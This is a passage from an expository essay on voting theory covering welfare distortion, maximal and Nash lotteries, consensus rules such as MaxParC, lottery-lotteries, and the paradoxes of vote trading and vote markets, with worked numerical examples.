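|---|---|---|
| Rule uses utilities | 1 | at least order m^(−2/3), below 0.94 |
| Rule uses rankings only | order m^(−1/2) | order m^(−2/3) |

Using rankings instead of numerical utilities therefore raises distortion by a factor of √m, and requiring the ordinal rule to be strategyproof raises it by a further factor of m^(1/6). Ignoring constants, this second factor is 2 with 64 options and 10 with a million. It is even smaller when each voter's utilities add up to 1, where the best strategyproof ordinal rules have a distortion of order √(m log m). One of them, the harmonic rule, picks an option uniformly at random half the time and otherwise draws a random voter and picks her k-th choice with probability proportional to 1/k.

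These results depend heavily on the scaling. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015) shows that without any scaling, no strategyproof lottery rule can guarantee more than 1/m of the maximum welfare when there are enough voters, so choosing an option uniformly at random, without any ballots, does as well as any of them. The results also depend on whether the rule can use a lottery. When utilities add up to 1, *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) still gives √m as the best distortion for lottery rules, but m² for rules without lotteries. A rule without lotteries may have to elect an option that is the favourite of only one voter in m. Those voters may be nearly indifferent and value it at barely 1/m, while everyone else values some other option at about a half.

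Voters can reduce the loss considerably by honestly reporting a little about their utilities. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) studies ballots that sort options by t utility thresholds. If the number of winners is fixed and each voter's utilities add up to 1, the best distortion for lottery rules is of order m^(1/(t+1)), where m is the number of options. With 1,000 options, two thresholds would bring it from about 32 to about 10, ignoring constants. In *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019), voters rank the options and also state their utilities for only O(log² m) of them. A rule without lotteries can then guarantee a fixed share of the best possible welfare, however many options there are.

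Other research treats voters and options as points in a space and a voter's cost as her distance from the winner. Random dictatorship does well in this setting, and *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) puts its expected total cost at slightly under three times the minimum in the worst case, for any number of options. Let X be the option with the lowest total distance. The drawn voter's favourite is at least as close to her as X is. Any other voter can reach that favourite through X and then the drawn voter, so his distance from it is at most his distance from X plus twice hers. Averaged over all draws, this gives at most three times the minimum. In early 2024, Ebadian and colleagues put the best possible figure for lottery rules between 2.11 and 2.75, so at most a modest improvement remains. However, distances aren't on a 0–1 scale, and a voter far from everything counts for more in the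 total.

### What honesty costs when people know what to expect

A worst-case guarantee suits a group that knows nothing about its members' utilities. If the group knows roughly what they are, it can look for the rule with the highest average welfare. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi do this for deterministic strategyproof rules when utilities are linear. They show that the rules to choose from are generalised versions of the median rule, then work out which one gives the highest expected sum of utilities.

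*Efficient compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) also relaxes strategyproofness. Two people have opposite rankings of three options, one preferring A to C to B and the other B to C to A, and both know this. Each privately knows her own value for C, t₁ or t₂, and both know the distribution from which the values are independently drawn. Honest reporting only has to be best on average, given what each person believes about the other.

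A and B both have a welfare of 1, so a planner who weighs the two people equally would choose C whenever t₁ + t₂ is above 1. To keep reports honest, the rule has to make people give up some chance of their favourite to get C. Suppose that when the sum is below 1, A gets a probability of 1 − t₂ and B gets 1 − t₁. The supporter of A then compares C, which is worth t₁ to her, with a 1 − t₂ chance of A. She prefers C exactly when t₁ + t₂ is above 1, so she has no reason to lie. But the two probabilities add up to more than 1. If the values are 0.3 and 0.2, A would need 80% and B would need 70%. Börgers and Postl prove that every honest rule that always makes the efficient choice would need the same average probabilities, so no such rule exists. If one person's utility counts for more, such a rule is impossible for a simpler reason: the efficient rule never chooses the other person's favourite,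 so it can't keep her honest by lowering that favourite's chance.

But the loss can be very small. Börgers and Postl computed the best honest rule for 80 equally spaced values of C. When all values are equally likely, the rule loses only about 0.015% of the best expected welfare. It differs from the efficient choice almost only when one person values C at about 0.07 or less and the other values it highly, in which case the rule doesn't choose C. Across 100 distributions of values, the loss was always below 0.025%.

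By comparison, a coin toss between A and B would lose 14% in the case with equally likely values. A unanimous strategyproof rule can offer nothing else to two people it treats alike. The quadratic lottery would lose 12%. Most of the welfare lost to ensuring honesty in this setting therefore comes from requiring honest reporting to be best whatever the other person does.

The low loss depends on both people being bound by the rule. If either could refuse it and insist on a coin toss between A and B, the loss would rise to about 2.2%, because the rule could then choose C only when the two values add up to more than 1.25. The designer also has to know the distribution of values, and both people have to share that belief, or honest reporting may no longer be best. The computed rule would also be hard to explain to them, since Börgers and Postl found no particular pattern in how it divides the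 remaining probability between A and B.

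## Which lottery rules find compromises, and can they be manipulated?

Börgers and Postl's rule requires knowing how the members' values are distributed, and few groups know this. Several other lottery rules don't need this knowledge and can still choose C for certain in the original example, where random dictatorship chooses it with 15% probability. But under each of these rules, somebody can gain by misreporting in some elections, because the rules elect an option whenever it is every voter's sole favourite, and by Hylland's theorem random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that do so. The rules differ a lot in how much a voter can gain by lying and how easily a lie can backfire.

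### A game played with majorities

Take nine voters who disagree in a circle:

- 4 rank A first, B second and C third.
- 3 rank B first, C second and A third.
- 2 rank C first, A second and B third.

A beats B by 6 votes to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Whichever option the group picks, a majority would rather have another one.

Suppose two players each name an option without knowing the other's choice. The player whose option more voters prefer collects the margin from the other. The table shows what the player who chooses the row wins.

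| | Opponent names A | Opponent names B | Opponent names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| **B** | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| **C** | 1 | −5 | 0 |

Always naming A is a mistake, because an opponent who notices will name C. Always naming B or C fails in the same way, so a good player has to randomise. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game of this kind has a mixture that at least breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. Here the mixture has to satisfy

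- against A: −3 × p(B) + p(C) = 0
- against B: 3 × p(A) − 5 × p(C) = 0
- against C: −p(A) + 5 × p(B) = 0

C therefore needs three times B's probability, and A needs five times B's. The result is A 5/9, B 1/9 and C 3/9. (In any three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.)

This mixture is the maximal lottery. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) credits the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and the first thorough study to Peter Fishburn in 1984. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applies it to training AI models. For any fixed rival, at least as many voters, on average, prefer the option drawn from the lottery as prefer the rival.

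A player who can name a Condorcet winner never loses, so the maximal lottery always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one, which is C in the original example. Brandl and colleagues argue that real elections rarely produce cycles. In one set of simulations they cite, elections with 15 voters had a Condorcet winner 98% of the time with three options and 59% with 50 options.

Adding option D, which changed the range-voting winner from C to B, makes no difference here because C beats D as well. More generally, a new option can affect the others only if it gets some probability itself. It can then help an option that was losing. Without C, A would beat B in the nine-voter example and win for certain, but with C, B has a 1/9 chance. *Distortion in Online Voting* gives a case in which a third option raises a losing option's probability from 0 to 1/3.

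### Two kinds of consistency

Brandl and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions such as continuity, only the rule that returns the maximal lotteries has two kinds of consistency.

Population-consistency means that if two separate groups of voters would choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too. Maximal lotteries meet this condition because the combined group's margins are the sum of the two groups' margins, so a lottery that doesn't lose on average to any rival in either group can't lose to one when the groups merge.

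Composition-consistency requires a rule to treat variants of the same option as one option, then divide that option's probability as it would in a vote between the variants alone. Suppose A comes in two versions, A1 and A2, which every voter ranks next to each other. The four voters who like A best prefer A2, and the other five prefer A1. The maximal lottery still gives A 5/9, and all of it goes to A1, which wins the separate vote by 5 to 4. Random dictatorship fails this test because only the voters who rank A first affect how A's probability is divided, so A2 gets all of A's 4/9.

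Without these conditions, an organiser could influence the result by splitting the electorate or adding near-copies of an option to the list. No rule without chance satisfies both conditions. Brandl and colleagues see their theorem as one way to settle the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet, because the rule elects Condorcet winners and also satisfies population-consistency, which is typical of Borda's method of adding up points.

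Their proof described an electorate only by the share of voters with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem to electorates with a finite number of voters. The extended theorem still requires an infinite supply of possible options. The paper leaves open whether the theorem also needs the assumption that copying every voter the same number of times doesn't change the result.

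### What the margins leave out

Margins measure how many voters prefer one option to another, but not how strongly. Suppose 51 people value A at 1, B at 0.99 and C at 0, while 49 people value B at 1, A at 0.01 and C at 0. A beats B by 51 to 49 and everybody prefers A to C, so the maximal lottery chooses A with certainty. This gives a total welfare of 51.49, while B would have given 99.49. In the original example, the maximal lottery makes the same mistake as the median and still chooses C when the two large groups value it at only 0.1.

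The loss has a limit if utilities are distances, but not if they are on the 0–1 scale. Suppose A and B are 2 km apart, 51 voters live just on A's side of the midpoint, and 49 live next to B. The voters' total distance is then about 149 km from A and about 51 km from B. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* cites a proof by Charikar and colleagues that the expected total under a maximal lottery is never more than three times the minimum. Voters who are nearly indifferent here still live a fair distance from both options, so even the better option's total can't be close to zero. Some rules that mix maximal lotteries with other methods guarantee a ratio below three. According to Shah, the best guarantee fell from about 2.75 to 2.5, and a new kind of lottery lowers it a little further.

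Maximal lotteries are not strategyproof either. In the nine-voter cycle, one of the three voters who rank B, C, A can pretend to rank C first and B second. This reduces B's margin over C from 5 to 3, and the lottery becomes A 3/7, B 1/7 and C 3/7. The probability of A, her least favourite option, falls from 56% to 43%. Both other options become more likely, even B, which she ranked lower, so she gains whatever her utilities are.

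When there is a Condorcet winner, no voter can lie to make the result more likely to be better for her than worse, but she can sometimes raise her expected utility. Brandl and colleagues' statement that nobody can manipulate the rule in this case is therefore true only in a weak sense. Suppose three voters rank the options Y, X, Z; X, Y, Z; and Z, X, Y, so that X is the Condorcet winner. If the first voter moves X to the bottom of her ballot, she creates a cycle, and each option wins with probability one third. The draw is as likely to give her something better than X as something worse. But if she values Y at 1, X at 0.1 and Z at 0, her expected utility rises from 0.1 to 0.37.

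Groups can manipulate the rule too. In the original example, all 40 supporters of B can rank C last. A then beats C by 85 to 15, C still beats B and B still beats A, so the lottery is A 20%, B 70% and C 10%. This raises the expected utility of B's supporters from 0.6 to 0.76. They have to coordinate, however, because the lie raises their expected utility only if more than 20 take part. If only six do, A's chance is 62.5% and B's is about 6%, and their expected utility falls to 0.25. A's supporters can't gain in the same way, because if they all rank C last, B beats both other options and wins.

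### The Nash lottery

The Nash lottery uses the numbers on the ballots. It maximises the product of the voters' expected utilities, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms:

log U₁ + log U₂ + … + log Uₙ

Here U is a voter's expected utility on the 0–1 scale, so the rule maximizes Nash's bargaining product with each person's worst option as the fallback. When 51 people slightly prefer A and 49 strongly prefer B, the Nash lottery gives B a probability of 1.

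We can check a proposed lottery without a computer. Move a small amount of probability, ε, from the lottery as a whole to some option x. A voter who values x at u(x) then sees the logarithm of her expected utility change by about ε × [u(x)/U − 1]. No such move can improve the best lottery, so for every option x,

u₁(x)/U₁ + u₂(x)/U₂ + … + uₙ(x)/Uₙ is at most n

Any lottery that passes this test is the best one, because the sum of logarithms has no local maximum below its global maximum. In the original example, choosing C for certain gives the three groups 0.6, 0.6 and 1. The test for A yields 45/0.6 = 75, and the test for B yields 40/0.6 + 15 × 0.3 = 71.2. Both are below 100, so the Nash lottery is C for certain.

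The same formula protects minorities. If x is a voter's favourite, her own term is 1/U, which can't exceed n, so her expected utility is at least 1/n. In *Rank Maximal Equal Contribution*, Aziz, Luo and Rizkallah (2017) call this property fair share. In their example, two voters prefer a to b and one prefers b to a. If a rule chooses a with certainty, the third voter gains nothing by taking part. Fair share guarantees her at least a third of her maximum utility. Under the Nash lottery, k voters with identical ballots each get at least k/n, so A's supporters are each guaranteed an expected utility of at least 0.45, whatever the others report.

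This protection need not reduce welfare much. If the two large groups value C at only 0.1, the Nash lottery gives A a probability of about 45%, B 53% and C 2%. Expected welfare is 44.2, compared with 45 for A. None of the strategyproof rules compared earlier does this well in both versions of the example.

But that assumes honest ballots. Suppose all 45 supporters of A agree to report a value for C below their true 0.6, while everyone else is honest.

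| Their score for C | Lottery (A, B, C) | True expected utility of A's supporters | B's supporters | The 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 21%, 0%, 79% | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 45%, 35%, 20% | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

A's supporters gain by moderately understating how much they like C. If they score C at 0.3, they appear worse off under C than they are, and the rule compensates them by giving A some probability. Their best joint report is about 0.23, which is worth just over 0.71 to them. If they score C lower than that, it has too little support to keep B out, and much of C's probability goes to B, the option they like least. If they score C below about 0.06, they end up worse off than if they had been honest.

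If everyone else is honest, a single supporter of A can lower her score for C to about 0.04 without changing the outcome. If she scores C at 0, A gets a chance of about 3.5% and she gains 0.014. But if the other 44 supporters of A have already scored C at 0, she does slightly better by being honest, so she has to guess how many others are exaggerating to know whether she should.

In *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) proved that when each faction has its own favourite, the logarithm is the only function of expected utility that gives every faction power in proportion to its size. They also list three drawbacks of the Nash lottery: voters can't easily check the count because it requires numerical optimisation, raising one option's score can increase another option's probability, and the lottery often uses more chance than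 necessary.

### A random ballot as the fallback

Under random dictatorship, an agreement to name C is not stable. Heitzig and Simmons get round this by making the agreement conditional.

Under a simple rule published in 2012, each ballot names a favourite and a proposed consensus. If every ballot proposes the same consensus, that option wins. Otherwise, the rule draws one ballot at random and chooses its favourite. In the example, all three groups prefer C to this draw. If everyone else proposes C, nobody gains by refusing, so everyone proposing C is an equilibrium.

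The agreement is a fragile equilibrium. Any one of the 100 voters can trigger the draw, either through carelessness or because they value C below about half. Failure to agree can also be an equilibrium, because a single voter can't restore the agreement if several people propose something else.

Their newer rule, MaxParC (Maximal Partial Consensus), lets a voter keep supporting a compromise when a few others refuse. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 30 means she approves the option if fewer than 30% of all voters don't approve it. To find out who approves an option, the organiser sorts the ballots from the lowest rating of that option to the highest. The first voter whose rating is higher than the percentage of ballots before hers approves the option, and so does everyone after her. The organiser then draws one ballot at random. Of the options that voter approves, the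 one with the most approval overall wins.

If everybody rates C above 0, everybody approves it and it wins for certain. But if one group rates C too high, the other can gain by refusing it. Suppose B's supporters rate C at 60. A's supporters can then rate it at 0, and B's supporters will still approve it because only 45% of voters refuse. A wins with probability 0.45 and C with 0.55, which is worth 0.78 to A's supporters. If B's supporters instead rate C at 45 or less, they stop approving it when A's supporters refuse. The rule then picks the drawn voter's favourite, which is worth only 0.54 to A's supporters, so they do better to approve C.

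This deters a whole group but not a lone defector. If one of A's supporters rates C at 0 while everyone else's rating is well above 1, the deal still holds, except that A wins in the 1% of cases where the draw picks her ballot. She gains 0.004. To remove that incentive, the others would have to rate C at 1, which would make the rule as fragile as the one from 2012.

When no option suits everybody, MaxParC and the Nash lottery can support a partial compromise. Suppose three factions of 45, 40 and 15 people each have a favourite that the others dislike, and the two larger factions also like a fourth option almost as much as their favourites. Both rules give the fourth option an 85% chance and the smallest faction's favourite a 15% chance. A rule without chance couldn't do this. Heitzig and Simmons argue that if such a rule let the 85 people secure their compromise, it would also let them make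 the other 15 people's votes irrelevant.

Simulations covered more than 2.5 million decisions, with voters who ranged from lazy to strategic. On a scale where 100% means getting one's favourite, average satisfaction was about 67% under plurality, approval, range and instant-runoff voting, and 61% under MaxParC and the Nash lottery. It was 57% under random dictatorship and no higher under the consensus rules from 2012, perhaps because full agreement was rare. The most likely option had an average chance of about 65% under MaxParC and 53% under the Nash lottery, so both left a good deal to chance.

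Most simulated voters typically preferred the results of majoritarian rules. Heitzig and Simmons reply that the loss of average utility is small compared with the inequality under range voting. In over three quarters of cases, the gap between the average and worst-off voters was at least seven times the loss. This is a good argument for groups that care about their worst-off members, but the figures depend on how the simulation generated preferences, which affected the results more than the voters' strategies did.

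### Lotteries over lotteries

Suppose three people have to choose a leader from among themselves. Each values leading at 1, being led by either of the others at 0 and having no leader at 0.1. Having no leader beats each candidate by two votes to one, so the maximal lottery chooses it for certain. All three would be better off drawing lots, with an expected utility of one third each. If they valued having no leader at 0.9, their rankings would be the same, and the maximal lottery's choice would be better for all three than drawing lots.

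*Voting Theory Introduction* (Garrabrant, 2022) begins a series of forum posts that leads up to a fix, which is to treat every possible lottery over the options as a candidate too. Voters compare these candidates by expected utility, calculated from the numbers on their ballots. The rule then looks for a maximal lottery over all the candidates, called a maximal lottery-lottery. To reach a decision, the group draws a lottery from it and then draws an option from that lottery.

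In the leadership example, an equal chance for each person now beats having no leader by three votes to none. But a coin toss between the first two people beats the equal chance by two votes to one, and other lotteries beat the coin toss, so the rule has to randomise over lotteries. Each person still ends up with the same chance of leading. *Open Problem in Voting Theory* compares the problem to the Colonel Blotto game, in which two officers divide their troops between battlefields and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. Each voter is a battlefield, and the utility a lottery gives her is the number of troops sent there.

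In the original example, the rule can distinguish a good compromise from a bad one. If the two large groups value C at 0.6, no lottery beats it and C wins for certain. If they value it at 0.1, a coin toss between A and B beats it by 85 votes to 15. But the rule doesn't help when 51 people slightly prefer A to B and 49 strongly prefer B. No lottery can beat an option that a majority ranks first, so A still wins for certain.

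It is also unclear whether a maximal lottery-lottery always exists. *Open Problem in Voting Theory* proves that one exists when the list contains only finitely many lotteries, such as those whose probabilities are whole percentages. As with the nine voters, each player in the game chooses from a finite list, so some mixture must at least break even. The post conjectures that one also exists when all lotteries are allowed, but the usual extension of the argument to infinite lists fails because payoffs can jump. An arbitrarily small change in a lottery can switch a voter's slight preference from it to its rival, which moves her whole vote.

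In a numerical test with three voters and three options, two grids of different fineness gave nearly the same probabilities, (0.262, 0.415, 0.323) and (0.263, 0.417, 0.320), which is slight evidence that the results converge as the grid becomes finer. One commenter proposed a proof but withdrew it after finding counterexamples to its method. Another outlined a proof for a weaker definition, under which the rule need only choose a unanimous favourite half the time. A third showed that lottery-lotteries arbitrarily close to maximal exist if a further conjecture is true.

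The original conjecture remains open, despite the title of a later post by lorxus, *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist*. The post replaces the majority comparison with one based on the geometric mean of voters' expected utilities, which is closer to Nash's product. In practice, a group could use whole percentages without resolving the conjecture.

### Leaving a grave decision to chance

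Gibbard found the rules in his theorem grossly defective. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) raises the related worry that voters can feel uneasy when every candidate has some chance of winning, including those most people find unacceptable. It proposes limiting the lottery to a short published roster, in which names can repeat, and drawing one entry from it, with each entry equally likely. The nine voters could use a roster of ten that lists A six times, C three times and B once. Anyone can check such a roster, and it leaves out options with tiny probabilities.

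This worry applies more to random dictatorship than to the rules designed to find compromises. Those rules choose C for certain in the original example, at least when voters are honest, and use chance mainly when no compromise is available. Chance is then easier to defend as fair. Diamond's argument for the coin toss concerned two people with equal claims, and the nine voters are in a similar position. If the group picks A for certain, five voters would prefer C; if it picks B, six would prefer A; and if it picks C, seven would prefer B. Brandl and colleagues follow Condorcet in treating such a cycle as a kind of tie. They quote Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, who wrote in 1992 that nothing could be fairer than this use of a lottery, but doubted whether society would accept so much reliance on chance.

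The fairness argument is weaker when utilities are available, because one option in a cycle can have much higher welfare than the others even though the rankings don't reveal it. Leaving the choice to chance would then be hard to justify to the people who would lose by it.

A single draw is also fair only before it takes place, but repeated draws reduce this problem. A group with a 15% share has an 85% chance of getting nothing from one draw, but its chance of getting nothing from 30 separate draws is below 1%. Heitzig and Simmons concede that few people would flip a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should be the household's dictator. They would rather have the couple make many small decisions under a rule that rewards agreement, so that they seldom need a coin toss. They add that a group can use the same rules to divide a budget or the seats in a parliament, where each side receives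 its share directly and nobody draws lots.

A group that makes frequent decisions can approximate a maximal lottery without collecting full rankings. It fills an urn with balls labelled with options. For each decision, it draws two balls and asks a randomly chosen voter which option she prefers. That option wins the round, and the group relabels the losing ball with the winning option before returning both to the urn. If the group also relabels a ball at random now and then, how often each option wins comes to roughly match its probability in the maximal lottery.

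This averaging isn't possible for a single grave decision. But if the nine voters refuse to use chance, something else has to break the cycle, and it may be no less arbitrary. Suppose everyone votes honestly, and a chair holds a vote between two options and then another between the winner and the third. C wins if A and B go first, A wins if B and C go first, and B wins if A and C go first. The chair can therefore secure any result by choosing the order.

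## What happens when stakeholders trade votes?

In the votes so far, stakeholders chose one option from a list. Many groups have to settle several yes-or-no issues, such as the clauses of a code of conduct, and their specification is the set of clauses that pass. Six clauses allow 64 different sets, so a group will usually vote on each clause separately rather than score every set. Majority voting on each clause doesn't reflect how much people care about it, but stakeholders can make up for this by trading votes. A stakeholder can give up her vote on a clause that matters little to her in return for another person's vote on a clause that matters more to her.

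Most research uses a model with an odd number of voters, who each start with one vote on every issue. A voter gives each proposal a positive value if she wants it to pass and a negative value if she doesn't, and a proposal that fails is worth 0 to everyone. The model assumes that utilities are separable, meaning the value of one proposal doesn't depend on which others pass. A voter's utility is then the sum of her values for the proposals that pass.

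### The case for trade

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock put vote trading at the centre of their account of majority voting in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Suppose three voters each sponsor a proposal that is worth 5 to its sponsor and −2 to each of the others. Every proposal fails by two votes to one, although its sponsor would gain more than the other two would lose. If voters 1 and 2 support each other's proposals, both pass, and they get 5 − 2 = 3 each. Voter 3 gets −4, so the total rises from 0 to 2. If all three voters agreed to pass all three proposals, each would get 5 − 4 = 1.

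Tullock also claimed that trade will reach the Condorcet winner if there is one, and will otherwise prevent majorities from cycling endlessly among sets of results. With several issues, a Condorcet winner is a set of results that a majority prefers to every other set. Casella and Macé (2020) write in their survey of theory and experiments, *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, that his models were too informal to establish either claim.

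### Three good trades that hurt everyone

Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, replied with an example of three voters and six proposals.

| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | Utility if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Without trade, every proposal passes by two votes to one, and each voter has a utility of 2. But voter 2 only mildly favours X, which voter 3 strongly opposes, and voter 3 only mildly favours Y, which voter 2 strongly opposes. If voter 2 gives voter 3 her vote on X in return for his vote on Y, both proposals fail. Each trader gives up a gain of 2 but avoids a loss of 4. Voter 1, who wanted both proposals, loses 6.

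Similar trades are then open to the other pairs.

| Trade | Proposals it defeats | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trade | none | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Voter 2 gives X to voter 3 for Y | X and Y | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Voter 1 gives W to voter 2 for Z | W and Z | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Voter 1 gives V to voter 3 for T | V and T | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every trade gives each trader 2 points. But each voter makes two trades and loses 6 points from the one she is left out of, so all three end up with 0 points instead of 2.

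Refusing to trade would not have protected voter 1. If she stays out, voters 2 and 3 can make a second trade with each other that defeats W and V. This leaves them with 5 each and voter 1 with −8, her worst possible result.

The traders can impose these losses because the votes they exchange are pivotal. A trade helps both traders only if it changes at least two results, so each must hand over a vote that decides an issue. Each trader gives up a vote on an issue she is winning and cares about less, and receives one on an issue she is losing and cares about more. The vote she gives up was also keeping other people on the winning side, and they have no say in the trade. When a trade reverses a result that one vote decided, the two traders come from opposite sides, so the reversal hurts one more person than it helps among everyone else. With three voters, the third voter loses on both issues.

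The total effect depends on how strongly the minorities feel. If every −4 in the table were a −6, the same three trades would raise each voter's utility from −2 to 0, as Buchanan and Tullock would expect. The example therefore shows that trade can hurt, but not that it usually does. Riker and Brams thought that occasional trading is probably beneficial and blamed the paradox on systematic trading. In their example, though, the first trade alone lowers total utility from 6 to 4.

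### When trading stops

One trade creates openings for another, so trading could go on forever. Casella and Palfrey (2018) model this process in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*. In their model, votes are physical ballots that people hand over, so nobody can break a promise, and people consider only a trade's immediate effect. An allocation of votes is stable if no group can make all its members better off by trading votes.

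Some finite sequence of trades provably always leads to a stable allocation of votes, however many voters and issues there are. If every available trade has some chance of happening next, voters will eventually reach a stable allocation. If they trade only in pairs and never include votes that don't affect the result, every sequence of trades ends.

The reason is simplest when one vote decides each issue. Give each voter a score by multiplying the number of votes she holds on each issue by how much she cares about it, ignoring the sign, and adding up the results. In Riker and Brams's example, everyone starts with 18. When voter 2 swaps a vote on an issue worth 2 for a vote on an issue worth 4, her score rises to 20. Every trade raises both traders' scores, and no score can exceed 54, which a voter would have if she held all the votes. (A trade that reverses a more lopsided result can lower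 a score, but this can happen only a limited number of times.)

Vote trades in larger groups can cycle. Suppose four of seven voters each sponsor a proposal that is worth 2 to its sponsor and −1 to each of the other three sponsors, while the remaining three voters like all four proposals. Without trading, every proposal passes by four votes to three, leaving each sponsor with −1. The sponsors can trade votes to defeat all four proposals, which raises each of them to 0. Two of them can then gain by trading back to revive their own proposals, which gives them 1 each and leaves the other two with −2 each. The other two respond by reviving theirs, which returns all four sponsors to −1.

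If the whole group can trade together, any stable result is efficient, because the voters would all trade to reach any set of results that was better for everyone. The final row of Riker and Brams's example is therefore not stable, since all three voters would agree to undo their trades. A pair would then start trading again, so that sequence never ends. A different sequence, the pair of trades between voters 2 and 3, does end and leaves utilities of −8, 5 and 5. That result is efficient, but its total utility is 2, compared with 6 before anyone traded.

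Casella and Palfrey also show that trade need not end at the Condorcet winner. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the set of results the group would get without trade, because in any other set a minority gets its way on some issue, and a majority would prefer the same set with that issue reversed. So trade can at best return the group to the results it would have had without trading. Trade always does this when there are only three voters or two issues, but not in general.

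In an example with five voters and three proposals, all three proposals pass if no one trades votes, and this outcome is the Condorcet winner. After three trades, two of the proposals fail, and total welfare, with each voter's utilities on a 0–1 scale, falls from 2.90 to 2.59. Three of the five voters would prefer the original outcome, but they can't restore it on their own because one of the other two now holds three of the five votes on a proposal that would have to pass.

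More foresight doesn't help. If people judge a trade by the final result it will lead to, there may be no stable allocation that the group can reach, as Casella and Macé explain. Trade also can't lead back to the Condorcet winner, because the first traders would have to prefer the final result to the one they started with.

In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2017) tested the theory of pairwise trading with students in committees of five. Each committee had two or three issues and traded for two or three minutes, with extra time after each trade. A student could offer one vote for another and saw how a trade would change the results before confirming it. The allocation of votes was stable at the end of 76% of rounds with two issues and 64% of rounds in both versions with three. More than 80% of all rounds ended at most one trade away from stability.

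The theory also predicted which types of voter would gain or lose votes on each issue. Average holdings moved in the predicted direction in all 29 cases, though less than half as far as predicted. Where the theory predicted that a student would have no votes left, students held 0.56 votes on average.

The individual trades fit the theory less well. Many changed no result, and students instead built up votes on the issues they valued most, perhaps to protect themselves against other people's trades. Stability is also fairly easy to reach. In the two-issue committees, a single random swap had at least a 30% chance of making any unstable allocation stable, although the students still came closer to stability than simulated random traders did.

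### Bundles

A chair who decides which proposals go into the same bill can produce the same result as a vote trade without anyone exchanging votes. In the example where each proposal is worth 5 to its sponsor and −2 to the others, a single bill containing all three would pass unanimously.

But the chair may have other aims. Casella and Macé describe an example by Câmara and Eguia (2017) in which each proposal is worth only 3 to its sponsor and still −2 to each of the other two voters. Each proposal fails in a separate vote. If all three passed, everyone would lose 1, so everyone would also reject a bill that contained all three.

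A chair who wants to pass all three proposals anyway can cut each in half and write three bills, each combining halves of two sponsors' proposals. Each bill is worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 to those two sponsors and −2 to the third voter, so it passes by two votes to one. Passing all three bills enacts all three proposals and leaves each voter with 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1. This is worse for everyone than if all three bills had failed, even though each voter supported two of them.

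Câmara and Eguia proved that, for a broad range of preferences, the agenda that passes the most proposals never leaves a majority of voters better off. Their model assumes that the chair knows every voter's exact preferences and can divide issues at will. Budget lines are easy to divide, but bans and veto rights usually aren't. A chair can also attach a mildly unpopular proposal to a popular bundle, which requires no dividing and much less knowledge of what voters want.

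### Votes for money

Payments could in principle protect the people who lose from a trade, since someone with a lot at stake would compensate the sellers by buying their votes. But a market for votes doesn't work like other markets, even apart from the objection that the rich could buy more.

Casella and Macé use an example with three voters to explain the problem. Ann values a proposal at 12, Alex values it at 10, and Bob values it at −30. It would pass by two votes to one, although Bob would lose more than Ann and Alex together would gain. If Bob paid each of them 13 to sell their votes, all three would be better off than if the proposal passed. But Bob needs only one extra vote to win, so at any price below 30 he buys only one.

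- Above 12, Ann and Alex both want to sell, and there are too many votes for sale.
- Below 10, neither of them sells.
- Between 10 and 12, Alex sells. Bob then has a majority, so Ann's vote is worthless and she wants to sell it too.

Therefore, no price matches supply and demand. The same problem arises in any such market with more than two voters who don't all agree, because the value of a vote depends on who holds the other votes.

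One solution is to have someone coordinate the sale. In a model by Philipson and Snyder, a manager allows trades only if everyone in the majority offers to sell, which protects all of them but blocks some good trades. Suppose a proposal would make two voters lose 4 each and three others gain 1, 1 and 5. It should fail, because the losses total 8 and the gains total 7. But if the three sellers share the money equally, the one who would gain 5 won't accept less than 5. The buyers would then have to pay at least 15 to avoid losing 8, so they won't buy and the proposal passes.

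Casella and colleagues found another solution in 2012. In their model, people can randomise between buying and selling, and the price only has to balance supply and demand on average. Nobody knows the others' values, and every voter is equally likely to be on either side. With 101 voters, the person who cares most tries to buy 50 votes, which together with her own would give her a majority. The person who cares second most randomises between selling and trying to buy 50 votes. The other 99 offer to sell. Whenever votes change hands, one buyer ends up with a majority and decides alone.

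That buyer cares a great deal, but her vote decides the issue even if nearly everyone else disagrees. In a large enough group, average welfare is therefore lower than under ordinary majority voting. The market also does badly when everyone knows which side is the minority. Casella and Turban showed in 2014 that, if everyone's values come from the same distribution, the minority wins more often than it should. As the electorate grows, the minority's chance of winning approaches one half, whatever its size, whereas a random ballot would give a 10% minority a 10% chance.

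An experiment with two voters against three supported the theory. In an open market, the minority won too often and welfare was lower than under majority voting. When the two groups' leaders bargained instead, the minority won too rarely, but welfare was higher than under majority voting. Casella and Macé conclude that neither exchanging votes nor selling them reliably improves on majority voting, but they are more hopeful about rules that let people move their own votes between issues.

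### Does chance help?

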